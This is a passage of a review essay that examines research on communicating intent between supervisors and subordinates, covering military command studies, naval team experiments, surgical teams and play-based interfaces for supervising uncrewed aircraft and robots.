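Miller's five methods cover the objective, the steps, the outcomes to avoid and the constraints, but none is specifically for stating purposes or reasons, and that omission can matter. Suppose the supervisor wants the valley searched before noon because a rescue team will walk up it then, and the drone's camera shows a landslide across the path. A drone given only the goal has no reason to report the landslide, because it has no bearing on whether the hiker is there, but a subordinate who knew about the rescue team would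 report it at once.

Reasons and limits also help the supervisor interpret what she hears. If the drone turns back early and she knows only its goal, she can't tell a sensible decision from a fault. If both sides have agreed that it must avoid strong winds, she has a likely explanation. The broader definition therefore suits an intent frame better, although it makes the briefing longer and harder to remember. Holder reports that Klein collected 97 commanders' statements of intent, which ranged from 21 to 484 words. Many did not follow the Army's guidance on content and structure.

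### Teaching software an operator's priorities

Priorities are hard to put into words during a mission because they change with the situation. *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams* (Schneider, 2020) proposes that operators tell machines what to do, for instance by calling a play, and that software estimate how the operators want it done. Schneider developed the idea at the US Air Force Institute of Technology with Michael Miller (not the Miller of Playbook).

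An operator's "operationalized intent" consists of a ranking of quality goals and a list of constraints. Quality goals are aims that a machine can trade against one another. For example, a drone that flies fast to stay manoeuvrable burns more fuel, so it can't stay over its target as long. The operator can override some of the constraints. For instance, she has to override a minimum safe altitude to land.

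"Operate safely" shouldn't be only a quality goal, because the machine could then trade safety away for other goals. Schneider divides it into a constraint against exceeding critical thresholds and a quality goal of staying within the normal range. The machine may then sacrifice some of its safety margin for something more important, but it may not cross a critical threshold.

To find out whether such rankings capture anything real, Schneider recruited seven experienced drone operators from an Air National Guard squadron. Each flew three simulated missions with interruptions such as a generator failure, a lost link or an order to attack. He paused each mission five to seven times and asked the operator to rank nine quality goals for the situation at that moment. He measured the difference between two rankings, A and B, as

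D = 2 Σ |Rₐ − R_b| / (n² − (n mod 2)),

where Rₐ and R_b are a goal's positions in the two rankings, n is the number of goals, and the sum covers all of them. The term n mod 2 is 1 if n is odd and 0 if it is even. Identical rankings score 0, and the most different ones score 1. With nine goals, swapping two neighbours gives 0.05 and swapping the top goal with the bottom one gives 0.4. Two random rankings differ by about 0.67 on average.

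The operators changed their priorities as the missions unfolded. In every mission, each operator gave at least two rankings that differed by more than 0.4. Schneider also compared the operators' rankings with one another at 19 points across the missions. The typical difference between operators was significantly above 0.4 at 12 of these points, though they still agreed more than chance would predict at all but two. When he left out the most divergent operator in each mission, the difference remained significantly above 0.4 at only four points.

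Schneider concludes that the operators were similar enough for software to model their role rather than each person. But removing the people who disagree most is bound to improve agreement, and software for a whole squadron would have to serve those people too. His results suggest that even trained colleagues can't safely leave all their priorities unsaid.

He then trained a program to estimate the rankings from 113 pieces of information about such things as the aircraft, the weather and the operator's use of the controls. He trained it on 16 of the 21 flights and tested it on the other five. At the moments when operators had given rankings, its estimates typically differed from theirs by 0.40 to 0.45, depending on the version of the program. These errors were clearly smaller than those from guessing, but still as large as the error from swapping the most and least important goals.

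The version that performed best over whole flights was also given the operator's identity and her current top goal. About 41 per cent of its estimates matched the operator's ranking more closely than the most similar quarter of operator pairs matched each other. This suggests that a single stated priority may help a machine estimate the rest, although the versions did not differ significantly at the moments when operators gave their rankings. Schneider tested the program only on the three scenarios used in training. He also did not measure mission performance, so his study can't show whether a machine with these rankings would work better with its operator.

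### A map of a fighter pilot's intent

In 2023, Swedish researchers studied what an uncrewed "wingman" would need to understand about the fighter pilot it flew with. They drew on eight documents about uncrewed aircraft and interviewed seven experts: four fighter pilots, one ground operator and two specialists in uncrewed flight. Each expert spent an hour talking through an imagined mission, set around 2040, in which a pilot and a wingman look for hostile vessels.

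The researchers arranged the answers on six levels, from top to bottom: the pilot's understanding of the situation, goals, values, plans, actions, and physical objects such as aircraft and data links. They then traced how choices on one level led to choices on another. In their model, intent is this whole structure, so a machine could look up both what a pilot wanted and why the pilot was doing something.

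The experts largely agreed that in a planned handover of the wingman from the ground operator to the pilot, everyone would follow the flight plans and a standard procedure. They disagreed about what to do if the link to the wingman failed unexpectedly and no one could restore it. Three fighter pilots and the ground operator would carry on as long as the wingman seemed to be following its search plan. The two specialists in uncrewed flight would abandon the mission, and one of them wanted the wingman to land or crash at a designated site to protect people on the ground. The remaining fighter pilot saw a risk that the enemy would capture secret information, and was prepared to destroy the wingman.

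All seven experts had the same scenario and mission goal, but they disagreed about whether the mission, the safety of people on the ground or the secrecy of the data should come first. A wingman that had lost its link could no longer ask its supervisor which to prioritize. Seven interviews can't show how common these views are, and people may act differently in a cockpit. The experts' professions may also explain part of the disagreement.

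## What happens when people delegate to people?

The US Army tries to prevent disagreements like those among the Swedish experts by having commanders issue a written statement of their intent with their orders. In *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and Woods (2000) tested whether subordinates who had received such a statement would do what their commander wanted once the plan stopped working. They expected this to happen often. In an earlier field study by Woods and others of technicians working with an expert system, the correct solution departed from the planned steps in 78 per cent of cases.

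### Four battalions and two surprises

Four battalions took part, each with a commander and four company commanders. Each battalion commander received an order from the level above to defend an area and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff had a week to turn this into their own order, including a statement of his intent. The company commanders then had a week to write their orders and brief them back to him. In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, Shattuck says the battalion commanders knew the study was about intent, but the company commanders thought they were only practising how to write orders.

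An investigator read the orders and wrote two unexpected situations for each battalion. In one, an obstacle kept the companies from completing their mission, but they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, they completed the mission easily and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck and Woods considered the statements of intent sufficient to guide the response in both cases. Each battalion commander said how he expected his companies to respond. The company commanders then thought aloud on video about what to do, and their battalion commander watched the recordings and judged whether each response matched his intent.

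Sixteen company commanders each faced two surprises, giving 32 episodes. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the responses, but Shattuck and Woods rejected six of those. In three of the six, the company commander stayed where he was only because he had misread the information, so his response matched by luck. In the other three, he made a substantially different decision, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines".

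| What counts as a match | Matches out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Everything the battalion commander accepted | 17 (53%) |
| The same, without the lucky matches | 14 (44%) |
| The same, without the lucky matches or the different decisions | 11 (34%) |

Shattuck and Woods give 34 per cent as their main result, which may be too strict. A statement of intent is supposed to leave the method open, so a commander can reasonably accept a decision he did not expect. If we count those decisions, the companies acted on his intent in 14 episodes. He could also have guessed what a company was doing after losing radio contact in 14 episodes, a count that includes lucky matches but excludes the unexpected decisions. On either measure, he would have been wrong in more than half of the episodes.

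These percentages are all imprecise. Even if the 32 episodes were independent, 11 matches would be compatible with a true rate from about 20 to 52 per cent. Episodes from the same battalion share a commander and an order, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

### Why they diverged

The company commanders who matched began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to procedures and the statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who failed to match generally didn't refer to the statement.

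They also made more specific mistakes. One wanted to move his company without enough time, so the enemy would have hit its flank on the way. A few refused to act until they had more information. Some didn't take into account reports of the enemy's position. Others stuck to their assigned mission even though a major event on a neighbouring part of the battlefield had endangered the larger aim. Shattuck adds that the two commanders sometimes disagreed about what a standard military term meant. If they define "delay" differently, for example, the subordinate may make the wrong decision while believing that he is following orders.

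Only the disagreement over terms is clearly a failure to communicate. A better statement of intent would not have taught a company commander how long his unit takes to move. Some of these officers may have understood what their commander wanted and still chosen badly, so the rate of agreement depends on their decisions as well as their understanding, and it probably understates how much intent the two sides shared.

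The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck found no sign that those who had served longer matched more often. This is surprising if officers learn a commander's implicit intent by working for him, although 16 officers are too few to rule out an effect.

Shattuck points out that subordinates need a commander's statement of intent only when events depart from the plan, but by then the situation the commander had in mind when he wrote it has also changed. Shattuck also says that army schools gave officers practice in writing such statements but almost none in interpreting them under new conditions.

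The study had no group that received orders without a statement of intent, so it cannot show whether the statements helped. Officers who referred to the statement did better, but officers who understood the situation may have been more likely both to consult the statement and to choose well. Shattuck and Woods compared decisions and did not test whether shared intent reduced the number of messages or made them easier to understand.

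Their results bear on Miller's third prediction, that teammates who have sorted out their differences beforehand will draw better conclusions about unanticipated events. The battalions had followed the Army's full procedure, including the briefing back, in which subordinates repeat the plan to their commander. Most still did not reach the match that the prediction depends on. Repeating a plan shows that both sides know it, but a commander who wants to know what a subordinate would do if the plan failed has to ask him about situations in which it does.

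### Talking it over afterwards

All four battalion commanders told Shattuck that they had learned a lot from the exercise. Watching the recordings helped them see more clearly how well they had communicated their intent, which is also one purpose of a debriefing.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's pooled results suggest that such discussions usually help. On average, people who debriefed scored about two thirds of a standard deviation higher than the control group (d = 0.67). If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who debriefed did better than about 75 per cent of the control group, compared with 50 per cent for a typical member of the control group. This 25-point difference corresponds to the "25 per cent" improvement they report, which does not mean that people who debriefed got a quarter more work done.

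This average does not test Miller's narrower fourth prediction, that teammates who debrief will predict each other better on the next mission. A researcher could test that prediction by letting Shattuck's battalions discuss their first two surprises, giving them two new ones, and counting the matches again.

### Training naval teams to volunteer information

Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty, of the American company Alphatech, studied what teams say while they work. The US Navy paid for their research as part of a programme on decisions under stress. One of the cases that led to the programme was that of the cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian passenger plane in 1988. An officer on board had passed on reports that the plane was descending, although his display would have shown that it was climbing.

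*Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams* (Sperry, 1995) describes an experiment in which 59 military officers and one civilian formed 12 teams of five in a simulated warship control room. Four members of each team gathered information about ships and aircraft in the Arabian Gulf, and the fifth, a tactical action officer, used it to decide which were dangerous and how to respond. Each team worked through one low-stress and one high-stress scenario of 25 to 30 minutes. The high-stress scenarios had more ships and aircraft to identify.

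Four teams then learned to recognise signs of stress and adapt how they coordinated. Another four learned the same things, and in each of these teams the tactical action officer also gave regular summaries of how he saw the situation. The remaining four received no extra training. Every team then worked through another low-stress scenario and another high-stress one.

The summaries closely resemble an intent frame that the leader keeps up to date. Green (1994) explains in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* that once the tactical action officer had given his assessment, the others needed to pass on only relevant information that deviated from it. So they could report by exception even though events kept changing.

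Entin and Serfaty wanted teams to move from explicit coordination, in which members ask for the information they need, to implicit coordination, in which teammates supply it before anyone asks. They measured this shift with an anticipation ratio, which compares the information people offer with the information they request.

This ratio can rise whether a team talks less or more. Suppose a team offers 40 pieces of information and makes 20 requests, for a ratio of 2. If it later makes only 10 requests, the ratio rises to 4 and the total falls from 60 messages to 50. If it instead offers 80 pieces of information and still makes 20 requests, the ratio also rises to 4, but the total grows to 100. The team has anticipated needs better in both cases, but it sends fewer messages only in the first.

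Entin, Serfaty and their colleagues found that the training improved performance, especially under high stress, and that trained teams moved towards offering information without being asked. Green analysed the half of the experiment run in Monterey, California. He also found the training effective, but found no conclusive evidence that stress level affected performance. His half had only six teams, two for each kind of training, so he could easily have missed such an effect.

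The improvement supports the idea that anticipation helps, but it does not isolate the effect of a shared frame. The trained teams learned several things at once, and they may have improved simply because they learned to recognise stress. Comparing the two trained groups is a better test of a shared frame, since they differed mainly in the leader's summaries, but each group had only four teams.

### Fewer questions, more effort

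Sperry compared the four best-performing teams with the three worst, regardless of which training they had received. The best teams moved further towards implicit communication, as Entin and Serfaty's theory predicts. They also got higher teamwork ratings and had more confidence in their tactical action officers.

But the best teams reported a higher workload than the worst ones, which is some evidence against the claim that a shared picture reduces workload. A possible explanation is that volunteering information takes effort, because each person has to keep track of what the others need. The best teams may also have tried harder.

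The teamwork ratings are less convincing than the communication counts. The same observers rated both teamwork and performance, so an observer impressed by a team's results may have rated its teamwork too generously. Two psychologists counted the messages separately, and in training they had agreed on about 85 per cent of their codes.

Sperry also describes two earlier Alphatech experiments, both at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, that varied the feedback team members received. In one, members of an air-defence team received feedback on their leader's current assessment of the situation. They did less explicit coordination, as Miller would expect, but their workload did not change and they made more errors. In the other, performance declined when the researchers increased stress, risk and feedback to subordinates.

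In the first of these experiments, the drop in explicit coordination did not indicate success. The errors may have occurred because subordinates who know what their leader thinks are less inclined to question it.

### A shorthand that only two people know

In the naval experiments, what teammates shared is hard to separate from how skilled they were. Weber and Camerer (2003) separated the two better in *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* by changing people's partners while keeping the task the same. They adapted the kind of matching task that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs had used to study how partners shorten their descriptions.

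Two students formed a "firm", one as the manager and the other as the employee. Each had the same 16 pictures of people in offices. The experimenter showed the manager eight of the pictures in a particular order, and the manager described them so that the employee could pick them out in that order. Both earned more if they finished sooner. They did this for 20 rounds, swapping roles each time.

One pair first identified a picture by describing two men and a woman, where they sat, what they wore, and the charts on their computers. After several rounds they just called it "PowerPoint". Another pair called the same picture "Guy hunching". A third pair thought someone in one of their pictures looked like their professor, Uday Rao, so they named the picture after him.

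After 20 rounds, Weber and Camerer merged two firms. They chose the acquiring firm at random, and a manager from that firm then described pictures to two employees at once, one from each firm. They ran 11 such sessions.

| Stage | Average time per round |
|---|---|
| Round 1 | 249 s |
| Round 10 | 95 s |
| Round 20 | 48 s |
| First round after the merger | 130 s |
| Rounds 1–5 after the merger | 111 s |
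| Rounds 6–10 after the merger | 61 s |

In all 11 sessions, the first five rounds after the merger took longer on average than the last five before it, probably because the newcomer didn't know the shorthand. The manager having two employees doesn't explain the slowdown alone, since groups of three that worked together from the start in five other sessions were as fast as the pairs.

The merger also slowed the employee who already knew the manager's shorthand. In the first round after the merger, she took an average of 114 seconds, and the newcomer took 146. The manager could no longer just say "Uday Rao", because the newcomer didn't know who that was, so the original employee had to wait through the explanation. By the fourth round, both took about 80 seconds. A supervisor who addresses two subordinates together can therefore lose much of the benefit of what she shares with one of them.

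The groups took almost six minutes longer over the ten rounds after the merger than they would have at their pace in the last five rounds before it (52 seconds). But they were much faster in their first round together than the original pairs had been in theirs. Some of what they had learned was still useful with a new partner, perhaps which details best distinguish the pictures.

This is better causal evidence than Sperry's comparison because the same people did the same job before and after the change. It supports the claim that shared knowledge reduces the time people need to communicate. But it provides little evidence about the rest of the intent frame. The manager always knew exactly which pictures the employee should choose, so the employee had almost no authority to make decisions. Weber and Camerer also didn't measure whether either person understood a wider situation better.

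Participants underestimated how slow they would be after the merger. Before the merger, they had seen both firms' times and predicted an average of 69 seconds over the ten rounds that would follow, but the groups took 86. Of the 43 predictions that Weber and Camerer analysed, 33 were too optimistic, even though participants could earn money for an accurate prediction.

Weber and Camerer's participants also tended to blame the slowdown on people from the other firm rather than on the difference in shorthand, even though they had good reason to suspect a misunderstanding. Miller, by contrast, expects declared instructions to help a supervisor tell a misunderstanding from incompetence.

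### What surgical teams say

For his example of the anaesthesiologist, Miller cites a 2003 conference paper by Turrentine and colleagues, *Studying communication patterns during surgery*. Communication patterns can show who speaks to whom, how often and about what, but they cannot by themselves show which messages a supervisor wants, or whether reviewing a plan helps her understand later messages. Testing the effect of reviewing plans would require comparing anaesthesiologists who had reviewed their subordinates' plans with others who hadn't. Miller gives no figures from the paper and mentions no such comparison, so the citation adds no evidence that delegation makes supervision easier.

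Other research on surgery suggests that what a team talks about matters for patients' risk of infection. Infection Control Today's *Good Communication in the Operating Room Prevents Patient Complications* (2015) reports a study of 167 planned open abdominal operations by the psychologist Franziska Tschan and her colleagues. Patients had a lower risk of infection at the site of the surgery when teams talked more about the operation, and a higher risk when teams talked more about unrelated things while closing the wound.

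Tschan says that talking about the procedure puts everyone "on the same page". If she is right, the teams were building a shared understanding by talking during the operation, rather than relying on one that made talk unnecessary. But the researchers did not control how much the teams talked, and teams may talk more during easy operations than difficult ones, so the comparison cannot show that talking prevented infections.

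A study of surgical teams found no link between how well two members knew each other and how often they communicated. In recordings of ten open operations, researchers counted 2,570 exchanges over 48 hours. They also asked six members of each team how many operations they had shared with each of the others. Ten operations are a small sample, and shared experience is only a rough measure of a shared plan.

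### Do good teams talk less because they share a frame?

The good teams in Entin and Serfaty's work may talk less because they understand each other, but they may also talk less because they are doing well. A naval team that correctly identifies an aircraft in the third minute no longer needs to discuss it in the fifteenth. A team that gets it wrong has more to talk about, because it must ask questions, correct its reports and decide what to do about the mistake.

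Experience could also produce both results. Officers who have spent years in a ship's control room may identify aircraft faster and know what to tell their colleagues, even colleagues they have never met. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give equally experienced teams different amounts of shared planning.

In 2018, Shannon Marlow and her colleagues pooled 150 studies covering 9,702 teams. Teams that communicated more often tended to perform somewhat better, so quietness isn't a reliable sign of a good team. The quality of communication had a stronger relationship with performance than frequency did, but quality is harder to measure. When researchers ask team members to rate their own communication, people who know they succeeded may remember it as better than it was.

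An earlier meta-analysis helps explain why the amount of talk matters less. Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Leslie DeChurch (2009) combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and found that teams that shared more information performed better. The relationship was stronger when members shared information that only they had than when they were generally open with each other. This fits the earlier calculation in bits, in which a report of something the supervisor already expects carries little information.

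In 2010, the same two researchers pooled 65 studies of what they call team cognition, which includes shared mental models. Teams with better-developed shared knowledge tended to coordinate and perform better. This supports the general idea behind Miller's first prediction, but most such studies measure what teammates already share rather than creating that shared knowledge in an experiment. Working together successfully may bring people's mental models closer, so again the better performance could come first. The result also doesn't show that the shared knowledge came from delegating a task.

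Having worked together before can even be a disadvantage when conditions change. *Team coordination dynamics* describes an experiment in which three-person teams operated simulated uncrewed aircraft in two sessions. In the second session, people worked with either the same teammates or different ones. The researchers then introduced "roadblocks", unexpected changes that forced the teams to coordinate in a new way. The mixed teams' coordination was more stable, and they adapted better than the teams that had stayed together. Across all teams, those with more stable coordination tended to overcome more roadblocks.

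This is compatible with Weber and Camerer, whose participants lost time because the new group lacked a shorthand for an unchanged task. The roadblocks changed the task, so old coordination habits could hinder the team. People who had worked with two sets of teammates may also have learned more than one way to coordinate. A supervisor who wants the benefits of both stable and changing teams could keep the agreed terms and goals when she changes a team's members, and have the team practise what to do when the plan fails.

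## What happens to communication, workload and performance when people delegate to machines?

The pairs in Weber and Camerer's experiment made up names such as "PowerPoint" as they went along, but people who command machines usually have to learn names that the designers chose. In one design for several uncrewed aircraft, the supervisor calls a single play for troops under attack instead of instructing each aircraft. The play sends one aircraft to watch over the troops and look for ways out, a second to survey the surroundings and a third to drop medical supplies.

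That shortens what she tells the machines. But Miller's claim for the intent frame is mostly about how much the machines have to report afterwards and how easily she understands them. Most experiments with plays have instead measured how well people do when they can give shorter commands.

### Capturing a flag with robots

In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple version of Playbook in a computer game called RoboFlag. Each participant led up to eight simulated robots and tried to capture the flag of an opposing team of the same size. Depending on the experiment, participants could steer the robots by hand from point to point, call plays, or do both.

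In the first experiment, participants could not predict whether their opponents would attack or defend. Participants succeeded more often and finished sooner with the delegation interface. In the second experiment, they performed best when they could both call plays and steer by hand, although they reported a slightly higher workload.

The second result is better evidence for flexibility than for an intent frame. Participants who could only call plays understood them just as well as those who could also steer the robots, so shared understanding can't explain why adding manual control helped. A simpler explanation is that manual control let participants step in when the available plays were clumsy.

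The third experiment compared eight interfaces. According to *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* by Furukawa, one of the researchers, they differed in two ways. The first was how much a single command covered. A waypoint command sent robots to a point, a play such as "patrol border" gave them a routine, and a "superplay" such as "offense" combined several plays. The second was whether participants could command robots one at a time, all together, or in any group they selected. The most flexible interface offered every kind of command for any group.

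Participants did better with the flexible interfaces when they had four robots, but not when they had eight. They also rated their workload higher with eight robots than with four, and higher when they could only set waypoints than when they could use plays. Furukawa suspects that choosing among so many options offset some of this reduction in workload from using plays.

A play's name shortens the description of what the robots should do, but the supervisor still has to specify which robots should do it, and the number of possible groups grows quickly with the size of the team. Four robots can form 15 groups, counting single robots and the whole team, while eight can form 255. If every group were equally likely, specifying one would take about 3.9 bits with four robots and about 8 bits with eight. These figures overstate the supervisor's difficulty, since nobody considers all 255 groups,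 but they suggest why a good set of plays might stop being enough as the team grows.

### What a simulated operator can add

Furukawa checked his explanation with a computer model of an operator. He broke the job into recognising the situation, deciding and acting, and gave each step a time and a mental load. He then ran the model a thousand times for each of the eight interfaces, with both four and eight robots.

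The model needed an estimate of how often an operator would have to intervene by hand. For interfaces that let her select the robots, Furukawa used these probabilities:

| Type of command | Four robots | Eight robots |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Play | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Superplay | 0.05 | 0.10 |

He also assumed that decisions take longer when there are more options. The simulated workload largely followed the participants' ratings. It was higher with eight robots, generally higher with waypoints alone, and high for the most flexible interface, especially with eight robots.

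This agreement is weaker support than it may seem, because Furukawa had already assumed that plays need less intervention and that more options slow the operator down. These assumptions are enough to produce roughly the observed pattern, but others might be too. His first estimates were also much too low for the two interfaces that commanded all the robots at once. They came closer to the ratings after he gave those interfaces the higher probabilities in the table.

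Parasuraman, one of the RoboFlag researchers, calls the evidence for delegating to several vehicles "preliminary" in *Adaptive Automation* and says that much more work is needed to find out whether the benefits last under high workload and stress. He adds that a system should be easier to predict when the operator, rather than the system, decides what to automate, but that deciding takes effort.

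### Is it the play or the automation?

A play is both a label that two parties understand and a piece of automation that does some work. In a comparison of plays with manual control, the label and the automation therefore vary together.

Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, asked six pairs of men to share a pool of simulated aircraft while each watched his own area. Their duties, in order of priority, were dealing with high-value targets, identifying and tracking military vehicles, marking civilian vehicles, and answering chat messages. They worked either by hand, with tools for managing the cameras, or with plays that controlled flight and cameras together.

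The pairs were more accurate with plays than with the camera tools or manual control. They also had the highest composite score with plays, which gave more weight to the more important duties. But an operator who tells an aircraft to monitor a road has less to do even if she doesn't know how it will do so. The extra time for her other duties could raise her score even without a shared plan.

Fern and colleagues measured the speed and accuracy of the men's responses. But a quick reply to a chat message would not show that a plan made the message easier to understand, because the man might have been less busy. The sample also limits how far the results apply. All twelve men were between 19 and 25, played video games for at least ten hours a week and already knew their partners. None had flown an aircraft or served in the military.

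A US Army experiment found a similar improvement with a different kind of help. Participants using a team of robots to surround moving targets succeeded 63 per cent of the time without assistance and 89 per cent with a software assistant. They also reported a lower workload with the assistant. The difference in success is large enough to matter, but again the group with help had less to do.

Automation can reduce workload even when nobody delegates anything. Parasuraman describes an experiment in which participants identified targets found by an uncrewed aircraft, rerouted a ground vehicle, answered messages and watched a map for changes. In one condition, software identified the targets throughout. In another, it took over this task only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the changes on the map. Participants reported lower workload in both conditions than when they identified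 every target themselves. They also noticed more changes, especially when the software responded to their performance.

The participants had not chosen when the software would step in, so agreed instructions can't explain their lower workload. A supervisor who calls a play may get the same relief, plus any benefit from knowing the plan. To measure the benefit of knowing the plan, researchers would have to keep the amount of automation constant.

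### When no play fits

In work for the US Army, Miller's group studied a harder case, in which the operator has no play for what she needs or only plays that fit it poorly. They call this a "non-optimal play environment" and reported three experiments on it in 2011.

They were concerned that people who get used to plays might cope worse when the plays fail. An operator might assume that the aircraft will do what it did last time, and stop checking. She might call the nearest available play because that is easier than working out what the situation needs. She might also be out of practice at flying by hand. These risks come from the same expectations that are supposed to save her effort on an ordinary mission.

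In a 2010 experiment, Tyler Shaw, Miller and their colleagues gave participants three simulated aircraft and commands at different levels of abstraction. They then introduced an unexpected event for which the higher-level commands were unsuitable, so participants had to take manual control. Participants who could use the highest-level commands and also return to manual control performed best and responded fastest to the event.

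The quick response gives some support to Miller's third prediction, that earlier agreement helps even when something unanticipated happens. Knowing what the aircraft should have been doing may have made the unusual event stand out, as Miller would expect. But the plays may also have left participants with enough free time to notice it. Response time includes noticing the event, deciding what to do and giving the command, so it does not measure how fast participants understood a report.

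It would help to repeat the experiment with two equally busy groups, only one of which knew the plan. If both responded at the same speed, free time would be a better explanation than knowing the plan. The supervisor should have discussed only some of the surprises beforehand.

### Plays for pilots

Airline pilots already delegate much of their flying to automation, but they normally have another pilot to talk to. Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa studied a future cockpit with one pilot and an autonomous teammate that shares tasks, authority and responsibility. Their Playbook interface let the pilot call a play and then modify it together with the teammate.

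Twenty pilots evaluated the interface and preferred it because they thought it supported better collaboration. In interviews, they emphasised the need for human-like communication when making decisions. So the pilots did not see a set of plays as a replacement for conversation. This fits Miller's account if most of the conversation happens while pilots are choosing or changing a play. Preferences can't show whether most of it happens then, or whether the pilots would need fewer messages later in the flight.

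*Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming* (Lachter, Brandt and Shively, 2017) describes a simulation from a related NASA project in which participants monitored 30 aircraft from the ground. They alerted pilots who had strayed from their path or missed a warning, and chose new routes or airports because of bad weather, system failures or medical emergencies. They did this both with and without a set of tools for working with the automation.

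The tools included plays that specified a goal, what the automation would do and what the operator would do. When the software recommended an airport, the operator could see the reasons and the weight it gave to each factor. She could then use sliders to adjust the weights to her own priorities. One participant liked seeing how the computer's decision differed from their own. This resembles model reconciliation, except that the person does the comparing.

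The participants strongly preferred working with the tools. When asked afterwards whether the tools had reduced their workload, they gave an average rating of 8.33 out of 9. The ratings they gave during the task were less conclusive. Average workload was 1.7 with the tools and 2.3 without them, and a difference at least this large would occur about 7 per cent of the time if the tools had no effect (p = .07).

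Participants also thought the system made too many announcements. Adding plays does not reduce messages if designers add alerts at the same time. To get the benefit Miller describes, designers would also have to remove reports that the operator can now predict.

More seriously, participants did not always understand the goal of a play. They could call it by name, and the software could carry it out, without both sides sharing the intent. The operator may then know which button to press but be unable to tell whether a change of route serves the goal. Teaching the names of plays is therefore not enough to create an intent frame.

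The tools helped one participant follow an agreed procedure. Without them, this person had sometimes been too busy to look at the paper checklist and had forgotten it. A play that brings up the next step can prevent this even if the operator doesn't understand the step's purpose, so it is partly a memory aid.

Lachter and colleagues concluded that plays let people move negotiation to less urgent periods and create a shared language. This is close to Miller's idea of displaced transparency, but the simulation did not test it separately because participants received the plays, reasons, sliders and alerts together. Any improvement could have come from one of them or from the combination.

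Another reason for caution is that the software that recommended airports could already plan routes quickly, and this was useful before the researchers added plays in the later ground version. In 2010, five teams of pilots used a cockpit version without plays to find landing sites for damaged aircraft. In bad weather, it helped them decide much faster and somewhat better.

### Offering information to an artificial pilot

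Researchers can find out whether an intent frame reduces communication only by recording what people and machines tell each other. Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and Nancy Cooke recorded teams that communicated by text message while operating a simulated uncrewed aircraft. A navigator worked out where the aircraft should go and what limits applied there, a pilot controlled the aircraft, and a photographer took pictures of the targets.

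The researchers compared 30 teams with three kinds of pilot. In ten teams, the pilot was a computer program, which the researchers called a synthetic teammate. In another ten, it was an inexperienced person. In the other ten, it was a member of the research team who knew how to coordinate the work and asked for information at the right time.

The researchers counted how often teammates "pushed" information, by offering it before anyone asked, and "pulled" it, by asking for it. Entin and Serfaty used the same distinction in their naval experiments. All-human teams pushed more information than teams with the synthetic pilot, and teams that pushed more tended to perform better and handle unexpected events better.

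The teams with the synthetic pilot, which communicated less, did about as well overall as teams with an inexperienced human pilot but processed targets less efficiently. Communicating less therefore did not indicate a stronger intent frame.

The synthetic pilot could also handle only a limited range of wording, so its teammates had to phrase their messages carefully. This could discourage people from offering information even when they knew what the pilot needed. Other researchers have restricted the language of teams in simulated search and rescue. Changing how easily people can say something is different from changing how much of the plan they share. If a team sends fewer words under such restrictions, we can't count the whole reduction as a benefit of shared intent.

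Teams with the experienced human pilot come closest to showing what a good common plan might do. The pilot knew which information had to arrive before each photograph and could prompt the others for it. These teams processed targets most efficiently, but the pilot was also better at the job, so their efficiency could be due to the plan, the pilot's skill, or both.

A later analysis of text messages at Arizona State University measured the variety of messages as well as their number. It counted a message as unique if it had new content or a new combination of sender and recipient. High-performing teams had more unique interactions than middling ones. Teams also generally had more unique interactions on missions with unfamiliar faults than on those without.

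This fits the idea that familiar reports are enough while events follow a familiar pattern, but people need new messages when events depart from that pattern. This is a problem for designers who restrict a machine's vocabulary to the terms in its plays, because the machine may communicate efficiently on a normal mission but be unable to describe a fault that ends the mission.

### A robot that predicts its partner

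Miller cites an improvement of 44 to 75 per cent from Talamadupula and colleagues' analytic experiment on a robot's planning. The robot predicted a person's plan so that the two would not need the same resource at the same time.

The robot's knowledge was one-sided. Suppose it predicts that a medic will need a particular first-aid kit and takes a different one. The medic benefits even if she knows nothing about the robot's plan. But if she sees it leave the room, she can't tell whether it has finished its job or gone to look for a kit. An intent frame would let her anticipate the robot's actions too.

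Machines may get better at predicting people without becoming easier to predict. Experiments on intent frames therefore have to test what the supervisor expects of the machine, as well as how well the machine anticipates her.

### How could an experiment isolate the frame?

The experiments changed several useful things, but none changed only whether a supervisor and a machine shared the intent of a task.

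| Research | What differed | Main results measured |
|---|---|---|
| RoboFlag | Commands available to the operator | Success, time and workload |
| Shaw, Miller and their colleagues | Commands available, and whether they suited events | Performance and response time |
| Fern and colleagues | Manual control, camera tools or plays | Accuracy, response time and combined score |
| Tokadlı and colleagues | No separate change to the shared plan | Pilots' preferences and interviews |
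| Lachter and colleagues | A set of tools that included plays | Preferences and workload |
| Demir, McNeese and Cooke | Who or what flew the aircraft | Messages, awareness and performance |
| Talamadupula and colleagues | Whether the robot modelled its partner | Conflicts avoided |

Demir, McNeese and Cooke counted messages between people and a machine but did not use the counts to compare teams with and without a prior plan. None of the experiments measured how long a supervisor took to interpret the same report with and without knowledge of the plan.

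*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 papers published between 2007 and 2024 and found much more research on assigning roles, coordinating work and developing shared mental models than on how teams form or improve over the long term. That leaves little evidence about Miller's fourth prediction, which concerns what a debriefing changes on the next mission. Another review, *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), cites an earlier review of 76 studies, most of which took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real-world work.

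A pilot study from West Point, the US military academy, shows that researchers can put parts of a military plan into a machine. Its robots coordinate by phase lines, marks on a map that show where units should be and when. The study compares this with leaving human operators to balance those demands themselves. This is a practical use of a shared plan, but the robots also take over some of the coordination, so the comparison has the same problem as the play-calling experiments.

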